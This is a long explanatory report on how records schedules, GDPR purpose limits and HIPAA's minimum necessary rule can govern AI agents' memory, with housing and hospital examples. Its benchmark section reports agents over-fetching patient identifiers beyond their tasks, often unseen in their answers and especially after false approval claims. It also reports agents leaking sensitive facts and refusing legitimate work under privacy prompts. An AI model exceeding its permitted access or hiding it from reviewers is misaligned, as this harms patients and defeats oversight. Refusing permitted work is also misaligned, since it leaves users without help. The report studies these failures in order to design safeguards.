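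The transitory category excludes data extracts if producing them changed the content enough to create a new data file, which the National Archives requires agencies to schedule separately. A profile that a model has assembled from many conversations could fall under this exclusion, although the rule does not mention AI.

In the memo, NARA considers copies of agency records used to train AI likely to be federal records, but the General Records Schedules do not cover data that an agency manages separately for training. An agency can ask NARA to approve a schedule for this data, and must treat the data as permanent until NARA approves one. A federal office that copied a year of chats into a training set might therefore have to keep the copies after the retention period for the originals had ended. NARA is considering adding such training data to the general schedules.

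### A schedule for the housing agent

The city housing office answers to its state, so it can use the federal categories only as a model. Its schedule might look like this, with illustrative retention periods.

| Item | Function | Trigger | Illustrative period | Disposition | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch notes | Completing one task | Task ends | 7 days | Destroy | State schedule for transitory records |
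| Draft letters | Producing a final letter | Staff file the final letter | None | Destroy, unless a draft contains reasons missing from the final letter | State schedule for drafts |
| Chats that lead to no claim | Answering general questions | Last message | 1 year | Destroy | State schedule for correspondence |
| Claim chats and extracted facts | Deciding a benefit | Case closes, including any appeal | 5 years | Destroy | State schedule for benefit cases |
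| Case summaries | Passing a case to the next session or clerk | Case closes, including any appeal | 5 years | Destroy | State schedule for benefit cases |
| Logs of calls that changed a case file | Accounting for changes | Case closes, including any appeal | 5 years | Destroy | State schedule for benefit cases |
| Other tool logs | Finding faults | Date of the call | 180 days | Destroy | State schedule for system logs |
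| Learned procedures | Handling claims consistently | Last case decided under that version closes | 5 years | Review, then destroy or transfer to the archive | New entry that the state must approve |

A log's function determines its row in the schedule, so the two kinds of log have different retention periods even if one database holds both. Each row has a single trigger that software can check. A legal hold would suspend any of these deletions, and the office would need proof that the deletions took place.

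The row for learned procedures is the least familiar. If the agent changes its rule about relatives' income in 2027, an auditor may still need the old rule in 2031 to understand a claim decided under it. The old version must therefore outlast every case it affected. To find the trigger date, the software has to record which version the agent used in each case. The row ends in a review because the old rule may show how the office treated a whole group of applicants, and someone has to judge whether that evidence has lasting value.

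### Where the schedule stops fitting

Clerks usually file a document under one function, but an agent can write a note that serves several. For example, it might save "Moved in with sister in March after her divorce, prefers calls after six." The date is evidence for the claim, the calling time is a convenience, and the divorce probably serves no purpose. Applying the longest retention period to the whole note would keep the mention of the divorce for at least five years, while applying the shortest would lose the evidence.

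The agent could instead write one note for each purpose, each with its own class and case number. This is probably the best default, but it has the drawback Jenkinson identified. Once "moved in March" and "after her divorce" are in separate notes, a clerk may no longer see that the sister's former husband could still be living at the address. The original chat preserves the connection, which is another reason to keep it for as long as the facts are kept.

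Classification can also go wrong, and the two kinds of mistake have different consequences. The office can shorten a period that is too long, but it can't recover a record that it destroyed too early. Let *p* be the probability that the shorter of two classes is correct, *L* the cost of losing a record that the office needed, and *K* the cost of keeping one that it didn't. The shorter class has the lower expected cost only if

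*p* > *L* / (*L* + *K*).

If losing the record is 19 times as bad as keeping it unnecessarily, the software should be at least 95% sure before it chooses the shorter class. Keeping the record still does some harm, *K*, part of which falls on the person in the note. If the office treated every doubtful item as permanent, as the federal rule does with unscheduled records, it would accumulate a large store of personal data.

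Volume makes both problems worse. Schellenberg believed that no technique could make appraisal mechanical, and archivists coped by judging whole series at once. An agent that handles 40 cases a day and writes 25 items for each produces 1,000 items a day. At 30 seconds per item, checking them would take more than eight hours. If a model classified the items instead and got 2% wrong, the office would misfile 20 a day, or about 5,000 in a 250-day working year. The National Archives recommends spot checks when an agency takes an inventory, and staff could do the same with the agent's classifications.

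The office can also reduce the number of judgements the model has to make. When the agent opens a session for a benefit claim, the software can give everything the agent writes the class of that claim, much as Capstone gives every message the class of its account. The model then has to identify only the exceptions, such as general questions and scratch notes. Any exception it misses, such as a remark about the sister's divorce, stays for the claim's full retention period.

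## Can purpose and time limits from the GDPR be built into agent memory?

An archival schedule mostly sets how long an office must keep a record, whereas the GDPR lets an office hold personal data only as long as it is needed for a stated purpose. If the housing office were in Lyon, it would need a reason to keep the remark about the sister's divorce for even a week, and it probably doesn't need the remark to work out a housing benefit. Software can enforce much of this once people have decided what the purposes are.

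### What the articles require

The GDPR's purpose limitation principle, in Article 5(1)(b), requires an organisation to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. Article 5(1)(c), on data minimisation, requires the data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for those purposes. Under Article 5(1)(e), on storage limitation, the organisation may keep data in a form that identifies people for no longer than the purposes require. Longer storage is lawful if the data serves only archiving in the public interest, research or statistics, with safeguards.

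None of these provisions sets a number of days. The controller must work out the period from the purpose, so a vague purpose leads to a vague period. Under Recital 39, controllers should set time limits for erasure or for a periodic review, so an expiry date can also be a date for reviewing the data.

Article 6(4) deals with reuse for a new purpose. If the person has consented to the new purpose, or a suitable law provides for it, the controller can go ahead without a compatibility test. Otherwise it must consider at least these factors:

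- any link between the old purpose and the new one
- the context of the collection, especially the relationship between the person and the controller
- the nature of the data, such as whether it concerns health
- the possible consequences for the person
- safeguards, such as encryption or replacing names with codes

Suppose the city's parking department wants to use the sister's address, which the housing agent stored, to check residents' permits. Both departments belong to the city, but paying benefits and checking permits have little else in common. The sister has never dealt with the housing office. An address is not especially sensitive, but she could be fined, and replacing her name with a code wouldn't work because the parking department needs her name. The reuse is probably incompatible with the original purpose. Using the same address to send the applicant her annual review form would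 clearly be compatible.

Article 17(1) gives people a right to erasure "without undue delay" on any of six grounds:

- The purposes no longer require the data.
- The person withdraws consent, and the controller has no other legal basis.
- The person objects, and the controller has no overriding reason to continue (for direct marketing, the objection is enough).
- The processing was unlawful.
- A law requires erasure.
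- An online service collected the data from a child.

The same paragraph requires the controller to delete data it no longer needs, so the office should not wait for the sister to ask. The right has exceptions, including one for data that another law obliges the office to keep.

Article 30 requires controllers to keep a record of their processing activities, including the purposes and, where possible, the planned time limits for erasing each category of data. An office with a good record can use these entries as a first draft of its agent's memory settings.

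### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Digital Omnibus has not changed any of these rules so far. The member states announced their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White reported the next day that talks on a final text can't begin until the European Parliament has agreed its own position. On 17 November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, the German news site netzpolitik.org's collected coverage of the package, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

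A June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would amend fourteen articles of the GDPR. A February draft, the Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would treat reuse for archiving, research or statistics as compatible with the original purpose without the Article 6(4) test. This would affect an office that wants to study its old cases, but not an agent handling a live one.

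The most disputed proposal is a new Article 88bis. According to noyb's *AI* (2026), a commentary from a privacy campaign group, it would generally let companies claim a "legitimate interest" as their legal basis for processing personal data in the context of AI. The group expects this to leave almost no limits on such processing. But the current GDPR requires a compatible purpose as well as a legal basis. Unless the final text merges these two requirements, a company's agent would still need a purpose and an end date for what it remembers. The housing office would gain little, because Article 6(1) already bars public authorities from relying on legitimate interests for their official tasks.

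Article 30 is changing through a different package, Omnibus IV. Member states' representatives confirmed the compromise text on 26 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus IV* (2026). IAPP's *A view from Brussels* explains that the text extends an exemption from record-keeping to companies with fewer than 1,000 employees that also fall below a limit on turnover or assets, unless their processing is high-risk. An exempt company would still have to delete data on time, so its software would need the retention periods even though the company wouldn't have to list them in the Article 30 record.

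### Tags and checks

To apply these rules, the software can tag every memory with a purpose, the people it concerns ("data subjects" in the GDPR), a legal basis and an expiry. The legal basis is one of six grounds in Article 6(1), such as consent, a contract or a task in the public interest. The expiry can be a date or an event, such as the closing of a case. The tags belong in the separate policy layer, where the model can't edit them.

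A write check rejects any item that lacks a tag or whose purpose is not on the office's list. Since the model proposes the tags, it could label the divorce "benefit claim", and a check that only looks for a filled-in field would accept it. The office should therefore also list the kinds of fact needed for each purpose. For a benefit claim, these might be household members, dates of moves, rent and income. A second model can compare each proposed note with this list. It will sometimes be wrong, but this is a much narrower task than judging whether a fact might be useful.

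The original chat is harder to handle because it mentions the divorce along with everything else, and the office may need it as evidence. The office can tag the transcript "evidence in a dispute" so that the agent handling everyday questions can't read it.

A read check compares the purpose of the current task with the purpose of each memory. The application should set the task's purpose based on how the session began, such as the form or case number that opened it. If the agent set the purpose itself, it could gain access to any memory by choosing a purpose that matched.

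If the purposes differ, the software looks them up in a table of approved reuses and withholds the memory if the pair is missing. People fill in the table in advance by applying the Article 6(4) test to each pair. They have to consider each direction separately, because using benefit data to check parking permits is different from using parking data to check a benefit claim. With *n* purposes there are *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs. Six purposes give 30 pairs, which one person could review in a few days, while 20 give 380. Most pairs can default to "no".

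Minimisation can go further than matching purposes. AEPD gives the example of an agent that replies to emails. The agent doesn't need the recipient's name to check the grammar, and it needs the name but no analysis of the text to send the message. In another example, an agent checking whether an employee is on the guest list for an event could ask the organiser about that one person instead of downloading the whole list. Similarly, a memory store could disclose to the housing agent that the applicant shares a home without releasing the note that records with whom.

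### Limits for derived memories

When an agent writes a new note from older ones, a cautious default is for the note to inherit the strictest limits of its sources. If *P*(*m*) is the set of purposes for which the agent may use memory *m*, and *E*(*m*) is its expiry, then a note *d* written from sources *s*₁ to *s*ₙ gets

*P*(*d*) = *P*(*s*₁) ∩ … ∩ *P*(*s*ₙ)

*E*(*d*) = min(*E*(*s*₁), …, *E*(*s*ₙ)).

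The agent may use the new note only for purposes that all its sources share, and the note expires as soon as any source does. It keeps the tags for people and legal bases from every source. If one source names the sister and another rests on the applicant's consent, the new note concerns them both and must be deleted if the applicant withdraws her consent.

Sometimes a note's sources have no purpose in common. Suppose the agent tries to combine the date of the move, which it holds for the claim, with the applicant's preferred time for calls, which it holds for arranging contact. *P*(*d*) is then empty, and the write check blocks the note. The agent can write two separate notes instead.

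The GDPR doesn't contain this inheritance rule, and a derived memory can have its own justification. The default also becomes too strict as an agent writes summaries of summaries, a problem similar to what computer security researchers call label creep. The agent's working rule that applicants often leave out a relative's income came from hundreds of cases, so it would expire with the oldest of them. But the GDPR does not apply to anonymous information, and a person at the office could lift the inherited limits after checking that the working rule no longer identifies anyone. This one would probably pass, though a rule drawn from two cases in a small town might not.

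### One request from start to finish

In June, the applicant opens her claim on the office's website and asks whether the rent she now pays her sister will raise her benefit. The application starts a session with the purpose "benefit claim" and her case number. A search finds five related items, and the read check determines which of them go to the model. The periods are illustrative.

| Stored item | Purpose | People | Legal basis | Expiry | Result |
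|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lives with sister since March" | Benefit claim | Applicant, sister | Public task | 5 years after case closes | Released |
| "Prefers calls after six" | Arranging contact | Applicant | Consent | Case closes | Withheld |
| "Sister holds a resident's permit" | Parking permits | Sister | Public task | Permit ends | Withheld |
| "Rent was €450", from an old claim | Benefit claim | Applicant | Public task | Last week | Withheld and queued for deletion |
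| Transcript of the March chat | Evidence in a dispute | Applicant, sister | Public task | 5 years after case closes | Withheld |

The model answers using the released note and the new message. It then proposes to remember "Pays sister €300 a month since March". Rent is on the list of facts needed for a benefit claim, and both sources have the same purpose and expiry, so the software stores the new note with those tags and lists both women on it. The model also proposes "Sister still upset about the divorce", but the write check rejects this because no purpose on the office's list covers it.

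If the agent then has to arrange a phone call, the application can start a subtask with the purpose "arranging contact". This releases the preferred calling time but not the rent.

The tags also help with several of the grounds for erasure in Article 17(1). The expiry shows when a note is no longer needed for its purpose, the legal basis shows which notes depend on withdrawn consent, and the list of people lets staff find every tagged note about the sister. A person still has to deal with objections, and with allegations that the office never had the right to store something.

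### "Assisting the user" as a purpose

If the developer had tagged every item "assisting the user", the write check would accept the divorce, because any fact about a person might help the agent assist her. The read check would release all the unexpired notes, because every task is a form of assistance and the two labels would always match. The old rent would also still be stored, because assistance has no natural end while the account is open. An auditor would find a complete set of tags on every memory, even though the system never refuses anything.

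The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) lists overly broad purposes among the new data protection risks of agents, because organisations may widen them to allow for open-ended tasks. In *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO asks for a specified purpose at each stage of processing, including for information an agent collects while running.

A reasonable test is whether a purpose would exclude some fact the agent might plausibly store, and whether an identifiable event would end it. "Deciding a housing benefit claim" passes because it excludes the divorce and ends once the case is closed and nobody can dispute it. A purpose can also be too narrow. If the agent stored the date of the move for "calculating the June payment", it would need approval to use the same date in July. Staff who receive dozens of such requests will probably start approving them without reading them.

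### What the regulators recommend

The most detailed advice comes from AEPD, whose February 2026 guide recommends dividing memory physically, by strict logical separation, or through searches that rely on how each item is catalogued. The tags described above are of the last kind, which is the easiest to get wrong because one mistaken label can expose a note to the wrong task. In AEPD's example, a login that a user supplied for one purpose should not be available for another purpose that requires a login. Physically separate stores are safer for data like that, with tags to manage the notes inside each store.

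The AEPD also recommends different retention periods for different categories of data, according to what each component of the system needs. To limit profiling through shared logs, it advises that a model serving several departments keep no content and log only the source and type of each request. Each department would log its own prompts under its own rules.

In some kinds of processing, the organisation or the user should be able to switch off lasting memory, if necessary for a single high-risk subtask. AEPD distinguishes this from prompting the model to ignore stored information, which does not erase the information.

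The guide warns about agents that learn from past cases. A customer service agent, for example, might store old complaints to handle new ones better. AEPD asks whether those memories need to identify the earlier customers, and what entitles the company to process their data each time the agent helps someone else.

France's AI and digital council (CIANum), an advisory body, is more concerned with how many places an agent keeps data. *IA agentique et protection des données personnelles* (CIANum, July 2026) warns that retention periods are hard to control when memories are scattered, as each agent in a larger system may have its own. A user might delete a sensitive file from a folder she shares with an agent and be unable to confirm that the agent's memories no longer contain its data. Outdated or contradictory facts can also spread from one agent to another.

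CIANum proposes a separate, isolated memory for each agent, limited in size, with entries that expire or are replaced by newer ones. It also suggests a way to compare memories across agents to keep them consistent and up to date. These proposals are hard to combine because isolation increases the number of stores, and a tool that compares them needs access to all of them. A central register could help if it held the tags and expiry dates for every store but none of the contents. It could then trigger the deletion of each item on its expiry date without giving one agent access to another's notes.

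The ICO says organisations should not give an agent access to information just because it might be useful one day, and that they need a justifiable reason for each use. The regulator compares this to the security principle of least privilege, under which a user or program gets only the permissions its work requires.

All of these texts are exploratory to some degree. AEPD describes its analysis of the technology as still under development and does not assess whether any specific system complies with the law. CIANum accepts that its proposals have yet to be tested. ICO (2026) promised in January to work with developers during the year to clarify what the law requires of them, and its report is expressly not guidance, according to Inside Privacy's *ICO shares early views on agentic AI data protection*. The underlying GDPR articles are binding, but how they apply to an agent's memory is still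 largely open to interpretation. CIANum wants the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, to issue recommendations on agents.

### Personal assistants and the people their users mention

The housing agent's purposes are easy to list because its job is narrow. A personal assistant might book travel, answer email and track medical appointments in one afternoon. Some of the developers and other stakeholders consulted by the ICO said that such an agent needs broad context from the start, because context helps it learn and give more personal results. Others preferred that users grant access gradually, as the system is shown to work properly.

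The case for broad context is serious because nobody can foresee every task for which a fact will matter. Suppose a user mentions a severe nut allergy while the assistant is arranging a doctor's appointment, and a month later asks it to order dinner for a party. If the assistant stored the allergy only for "medical appointments", the read check would withhold it, and the user could end up in hospital.

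This is a good argument for letting some facts serve several purposes, but a weaker one for storing everything under a single purpose. When the user mentions the allergy, the assistant can ask whether to use it for food orders as well. Her consent to the second purpose would remove the need for a compatibility test. Because the allergy is health data, the company would normally need explicit consent, which the ICO considers hard to obtain unless people have a genuine choice. Frequent questions also annoy people, and a user who is tired of them may agree to everything. The assistant could also look things up when it needs them, for example by reading the calendar when it books a flight instead of copying a year of appointments into its memory.

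A user's consent does not cover the other people in her life. She may tell the assistant that a friend is pregnant or that her brother has lost his job. Article 2 of the GDPR exempts individuals who process data for purely personal or household activities, so the user has no duties under it, but the company that runs the assistant is not exempt. The company needs its own legal basis for storing information about the friend's pregnancy, and because this is health data, it must also meet one of the stricter conditions in Article 9. That will often be difficult, since the friend has not consented. The AEPD's guide excludes domestic use, and the ICO mentions third parties only briefly, as people whose information an assistant might need.

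The tag for people therefore has to cover everyone a memory describes, but perhaps it should not contain their full names. If the company gave each person a single identifier across all its users' memories, it would create an index of what everyone's friends have said about them, which would be more intrusive than most of the notes themselves. Article 11 of the GDPR does not require a controller to collect extra information just to identify someone for compliance. A tag such as "user's friend", valid only within one user's memory, would be enough to apply a shorter expiry or to refuse health details. But a friend who wanted her data erased would have to give the company enough information to find it, perhaps including the name of the user who mentioned her.

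## What would HIPAA's minimum necessary rule ask of an agent's memory?

HIPAA's minimum necessary rule is the closest equivalent in US health care to the GDPR's data minimisation principle. It limits how much health information an organisation can use for a given purpose, and it includes a procedure that adapts well to software.

### What the rule requires

The rule appears in two sections of the federal regulations, 45 CFR 164.502(b) and 164.514(d). According to HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, an organisation must take reasonable steps to limit the health information it uses, discloses or requests to the minimum necessary for the purpose. The procedure depends on where the information goes:

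- For use by its own staff, the organisation must identify which people or groups need access to do their jobs, which categories of information they need, and under what conditions. Nobody has to review each use.
- For routine disclosures and requests, such as the claims a hospital sends to insurers every day, a standard protocol can set the limits.
- For all other disclosures and requests, the organisation must set criteria in advance and review each case against them.

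If a group of staff needs entire medical records, the organisation's policy must include an explicit justification.

The most important exception covers information that a health care provider requests or receives for treatment. A surgeon can ask another hospital for a patient's full history, and neither side has to trim it. The rule also does not apply to disclosures to the patient, uses the patient has authorised, disclosures to HHS for enforcement, anything another law requires, or anything needed to comply with HIPAA's administrative rules.

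Inside a hospital, access still depends on a person's role, but HHS accepts policies that let doctors and nurses see whole records. An agent that helps them treat patients can therefore have much broader access than a billing agent. The treatment exception depends on why the information is used, so it would not cover the same agent if it later used its memories of a patient's treatment to prepare a bill.

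HHS issued a final rule modifying the Privacy Rule in November 2026 (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). It takes effect on 19 January 2027, and organisations have until 19 July to comply (Gayed, 2026, *HHS Just Halved the Wait for Your Medical Records*). The 2021 proposal behind it included a new exception to the minimum necessary rule. *Meeting Minutes* (2026) from NCVHS, a committee that advises HHS, describes this exception as covering disclosures to health plans that coordinate an individual patient's care, but not programmes for whole populations. A hospital whose agent sends records to insurers should check the final rule for this exception before setting the agent's limits.

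### Retention periods and the end of a contract

The HIPAA Privacy Rule has no retention requirements for medical records, according to HHS's *Since the HIPAA Privacy Rule protects a decedent’s health information*, and organisations may destroy them when state or other law permits. Health Information Compliance Alert's *Reader Question* corrects the common belief that HIPAA requires medical offices to keep patients' records for six years.

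HIPAA's six-year retention rule covers compliance documents. Accountable's *HIPAA Medical Record Retention Requirements by State*, a guide from a compliance software company, lists these as policies, procedures, training records, privacy notices and patients' authorisations. The six years run from the document's creation or the last day it was in effect. *HIPAA Records Retention* traces some of the confusion about the rule to organisations that keep both medical records and compliance documents for seven years so that they need only one rule.

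HIPAA sets no end date for an agent's memories of patients, but the hospital's written policy on what the agent may read is a compliance document. If the hospital replaces that policy in 2027, it must keep the old version until 2033.

The Privacy Rule does deal with deletion when a contract ends. An outside company that hosts the agent's memory for a hospital is a business associate. HHS explains that the contract must require the company to return or destroy all protected health information at that point, where feasible. If this isn't feasible, for example because another law requires the company to keep some of the data, the contract's protections must continue, and the company may use the data only for the purposes that prevent its return or destruction.

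A company that returns the patient files but keeps the agent's summaries, embeddings and logs has not returned all the health information, so the contract should list these stores by name. The company may also want to keep general lessons, such as which insurers reject which codes, but it would first have to check that they don't identify anyone. Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) also suggests contract terms that restrict training AI models on patient data and let the hospital audit the company.

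### From staff roles to task profiles

Roles work for staff because a billing clerk does much the same work every day, but an agent might submit claims at nine and book appointments at ten. A single role covering both jobs would let it read appointment notes while billing. A task profile suits an agent better. It lists the fields the agent may read for one kind of task and what it may write to lasting memory. As with GDPR purposes, the application selects the profile when a session starts, and the code around the agent's tools enforces it.

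Existing access systems may not support this. *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality* (2026) describes agents that checked customers' identities in regulated finance. Their tools had broad permissions because the access system could not tie a login to one agent's task. Nobody had abused a tool, but auditors saw a problem because the agent could do more than a case required.

Profiles for a hospital billing agent might look like this.

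| Task | May read | May write to lasting memory | Basis under HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit a claim | Name, insurance number, date of service, procedure and diagnosis codes | Claim number, codes sent, status | Standard protocol |
| Check insurance cover | Name, date of birth, insurance number | Date and result of the check | Standard protocol |
| Answer an unusual query from an insurer | The claim and any documents a reviewer releases | Which documents went out, and who approved them | Individual review |
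| Send a payment reminder | Name, address, amount owed | Date of the reminder | Role-based access; the letter itself is exempt because it goes to the patient |

*PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the workflow's owner, rather than the agent, set such limits with a privacy reviewer or subject expert. Add-ons need the same scrutiny. *SkillScope* (2026) examined 68,312 "skills", packages of instructions that extend what an agent can do, and confirmed that 6,590 of them (almost 10%) collected data or took actions beyond what the user's task required.

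Checking every tool call against a profile goes further than HIPAA, which does not require a review of each use. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) describes it as a stricter rule that an institution may choose to impose on automated agents. There is also a legal argument for it. According to the commentary in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS's original proposal would have taken into account how well an organisation can limit the information it uses. Software can return a single field, whereas a clerk with a paper file can't avoid seeing the next page, so a hospital would find it harder to justify giving the whole file to an agent than to a clerk.

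### A billing agent and a psychiatric note

Suppose the agent has to bill for a patient's knee replacement. It needs the procedure code, 27447. The same file contains a psychiatric note about a depressive episode two years earlier.

If the agent's tool returns the whole file, the note enters the prompt. HIPAA's definition of "use" includes examining information, so the hospital has used the note even if the agent never mentions it. The note can then enter long-term memory through the session history, a summary or an extracted fact such as "history of depression". A month later, the agent could retrieve that fact while arranging a payment plan.

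With a task profile, the tool accepts only requests for named fields. In an example from *PrivacyPeek*, an agent that requested two blood sugar results by name received only those two values. A request for all fields also returned the patient's national identity number and home address. The billing profile would allow a request for the procedure code and block a request for all fields.

Keeping the depression out of the billing agent's memory is harder if the code appears only in a surgeon's free-text note that also mentions the depression. The hospital could have a separate program read the note, return only the code to the billing agent and keep nothing. The hospital would still be using the note, but the agent couldn't remember the rest of it because it would never receive it.

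After submitting the claim, the agent proposes two memories. The write check accepts "Claim sent with code 27447, awaiting reply" and rejects "Patient has a history of depression" because the profile has no field for that information.

The insurer then asks for the complete file as proof that the operation was necessary. HIPAA allows the hospital to rely on another covered organisation's judgement of what that organisation needs, if doing so is reasonable, but does not require the hospital to do so. The request is unusual, so a person reviews it, releases the surgeon's report and the X-ray findings, and leaves out the psychiatric note.

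HIPAA gives stronger protection to psychotherapy notes, which typically require the patient's authorisation even for many treatment purposes, according to Accountable's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule Doesn’t Apply to Disclosures for Treatment*. These are a therapist's notes on counselling sessions, kept apart from the rest of the record, so a psychiatric note in the general file usually doesn't qualify. The hospital should give the billing agent no access to the separate notes.

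*Agentic AI for Healthcare Claim Denial Analysis* (2026) describes a system that attaches handling instructions and passages from a summary of the Privacy Rule, including the minimum necessary standard, to its reports. The instructions restrict the report to authorised staff and leave the final decision on a claim to a qualified person. They help whoever handles the report next, but they come too late to limit what an agent reads while writing it.

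### How the rule differs from an expiry date

The minimum necessary rule limits how much information the agent may use for one purpose, and it applies again at each use. Unlike an expiry date, which limits how long the agent keeps a memory, the rule doesn't depend on the information's age. The billing agent was not allowed to use the psychiatric note even on the day a doctor wrote it, and an anaesthetist may need a twenty-year-old allergy record tomorrow.

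A memory that passed a check when the agent wrote it needs another check whenever the agent reads it, because what is necessary depends on the task. The note "Claim sent with code 27447" is necessary for following up on the claim but not for booking the same patient's eye test.

An agent's memory needs limits on both what the agent reads and how long it keeps the information. A hospital that limited every read to the necessary information could still keep an agent's memories of patients for decades without breaking the minimum necessary rule, and a single breach could then expose all of them. The rule sets no end dates, so the hospital has to take them from state law and its own retention schedule. An agent that reads a whole file when it needs only part of it has used too much, even if it forgets the file an hour later.

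### Do agents keep to the data they need?

Zharmagambetov, Pavlova and colleagues (2025), in *AgentDAM*, tested this with 246 tasks on working copies of Reddit, GitLab and a shopping site. Each agent received an instruction and a private document, such as an email thread, that mixed relevant facts with sensitive, irrelevant ones. In one task, an agent had to approve a code change using a conversation that also mentioned a colleague's upcoming absence. The agent revealed the absence in its public comment.

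An agent built on GPT-4o avoided such leaks in 63.8% of tasks. A prompt that explained data minimisation and gave worked examples raised this to 91.5%, but task success fell from 45.5% to 41.5%. Across the six models, the prompt reduced task success by between 1.6 and 5.7 percentage points, mostly because agents refused legitimate work.

These models are old, and *AgentDAM* measured only what agents wrote, since they received all the data at the start. *PrivacyPeek* measured what agents fetched. Its 1,182 cases cover 16 fields, including health care, and involve no attacker or misleading instruction. Every case can be completed without the unnecessary data, but the ten agents fetched some of it in 6.8% to 52.0% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate. A prompt against over-collection reduced the rate from 20.6% to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 48.2% to 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All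 ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

After each task, Zhang and colleagues removed the agent's access to its tools and asked a follow-up question about a sensitive fact. The agents disclosed the fact in 16.7% to 57.5% of cases, sometimes even when they had fetched nothing out of scope. Confidentiality warnings inside the data didn't reliably help, and for five agents disclosure was at least 3 percentage points higher in cases with such a warning. A hospital that only labelled the psychiatric note "confidential" would have a weak safeguard.

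The most relevant study for hospitals is by Lee and colleagues, who ran 374,000 trials with five models and 100 synthetic patients. Five of the nine tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, did not require the patient's identity. One tool returned names, addresses and other identifiers, which the researchers had replaced with fake values they could trace. A trial counted as silent access if the agent called that tool unnecessarily but none of the fake values appeared in its answer.

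The instructions ranged from no privacy policy to a strict one based on HIPAA, and in a separate condition agents were told to gather everything. In the other conditions, DeepSeek V4 Pro looked up identifiers unnecessarily in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. Roughly half of these lookups did not show in the agents' answers, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them.

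Most of the unnecessary lookups came from trials that pressured the agent. With a plain request, the three models made them only 0.3% to 1.3% of the time. When the user falsely claimed that someone had approved all tool calls, the rate was 43% to 76%. Claude Opus 4.8 made none in any condition, and GPT-5.5 made almost none unless instructed to gather everything.

The extra data did not clearly improve the answers, although the two models that graded them agreed only moderately. However, when told to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, Claude Opus 4.8 skipped 15.4% of the lookups that its tasks required.

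Lee and colleagues also tried checking each lookup before it ran. They used lookups that DeepSeek V4 Pro had proposed under the strict policy, where silent access was 3.72%.

| Who checks the lookup | Silent access that remained | Necessary lookups wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro itself | 0.02% | 1.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0.57% |
| A fixed rule based on the type of task | 0% | 0% |

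The fixed rule was guaranteed to be perfect because it used the researchers' task labels. The two models also received the criterion behind those labels, so all three results are best cases. They still support using task profiles. If the hospital knows the type of task, simple code can do the check, and a model is needed only to infer the task from free text.

Unlike these three studies, CIMemories, a 2025 benchmark by Mireshghallah and colleagues, tests memory that lasts between sessions. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) describes how the benchmark pairs a user's stored facts with tasks such as applying for a bank loan, and labels whether sharing each fact would be appropriate. Leading models shared inappropriate facts at rates of up to 69%, according to *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026). That rate is a strong reason to filter a billing agent's memories before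 the model receives them.

### What HHS has said about AI agents

As of early December 2026, HHS appears to have published no guidance on how the minimum necessary rule applies to AI agents or their memory. At the April NCVHS meeting, an HHS official said that HIPAA has no specific provisions on AI but protects health information whatever technology an organisation uses. The committee voted unanimously to recommend that HHS gather information on AI and patient privacy. Some members were concerned that the proposed changes to the Privacy Rule predated the widespread use of AI in health care.

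The same month, according to Morgan Lewis, the head of the HHS office that enforces HIPAA told a conference that the Security Rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology. The rule covers the protection of electronic health data. HHS has also asked the public how to speed up the use of AI in clinical care. In *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), EPIC urged HHS to put privacy first. An update to the Security Rule is not due until July 2027, according to the law firm Troutman (2026).

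Many health agents are outside these rules. Paubox's *AI agents reaching into PHI* reports on an IAPP analysis of consumer products launched in early 2026, including ChatGPT Health and Copilot Health. When patients connect their own medical records to these products, the companies' privacy policies and state consumer law protect the data, but HIPAA does not.

### Tasks that nobody can define in advance

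As with personal assistants, the main objection to task profiles is that nobody knows beforehand what information an open-ended task will need. If a manager asks the billing agent why an insurer has rejected three claims from the same patient, the cause might be a misspelt name, an expired policy, or a psychiatric diagnosis that the plan doesn't cover. A narrow profile could leave out the information that explains the rejections, but a profile broad enough for every possible cause would include most of the file.

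Some evidence supports the objection. In *PrivacyPeek*, the agents that completed more tasks also tended to fetch more unnecessary data (a rank correlation of 0.82), although GPT-5.1 had the second-highest completion rate and fetched far less than Claude Sonnet 4. A task may also have more than one minimum. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found that about 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, had several minimal sets of permissions, any of which was enough, compared with 3.2% of Google tasks. Similarly, if either a phone number or an address is enough to confirm a patient's identity, a person has to decide which one the agent should use.

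The best reply is staged access, in which the billing agent starts with the rejection codes, the patient's name and the policy dates. If these don't explain the rejections, it requests the diagnosis codes and gives a reason. Code can grant common requests automatically and send the others to a person, much as HIPAA separates routine disclosures from those that need individual review. The extra access ends when the task does. If most investigations need the diagnosis codes, staff can add them to the first stage.

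The approval must come through the software, not the conversation, because false claims of approval were so effective in Lee and colleagues' trials. They also recommend allowing logged overrides of refusals, because people may try to get around a block that has no exceptions.

Staged access needs a matching rule for memory. After the investigation, the agent should save "Claims rejected because the policy had expired" but not the diagnoses it ruled out. Otherwise the next routine session would start with information that someone had approved only for that investigation.

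Waiting for approval slows the work, which could be dangerous in an emergency. But emergency care is treatment, so a hospital can give a clinical agent access to the whole record from the start.

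## What happens when one rule says keep and another says delete?

A housing applicant who loses part of her benefit may appeal and also ask the office to erase everything its AI agent has stored about her. The office then has reason to keep the agent's notes for the appeal and reason to delete them at her request. Existing law settles most such conflicts, but a developer has to work out the answer from court rules, record-keeping laws and the GDPR.

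### Legal holds

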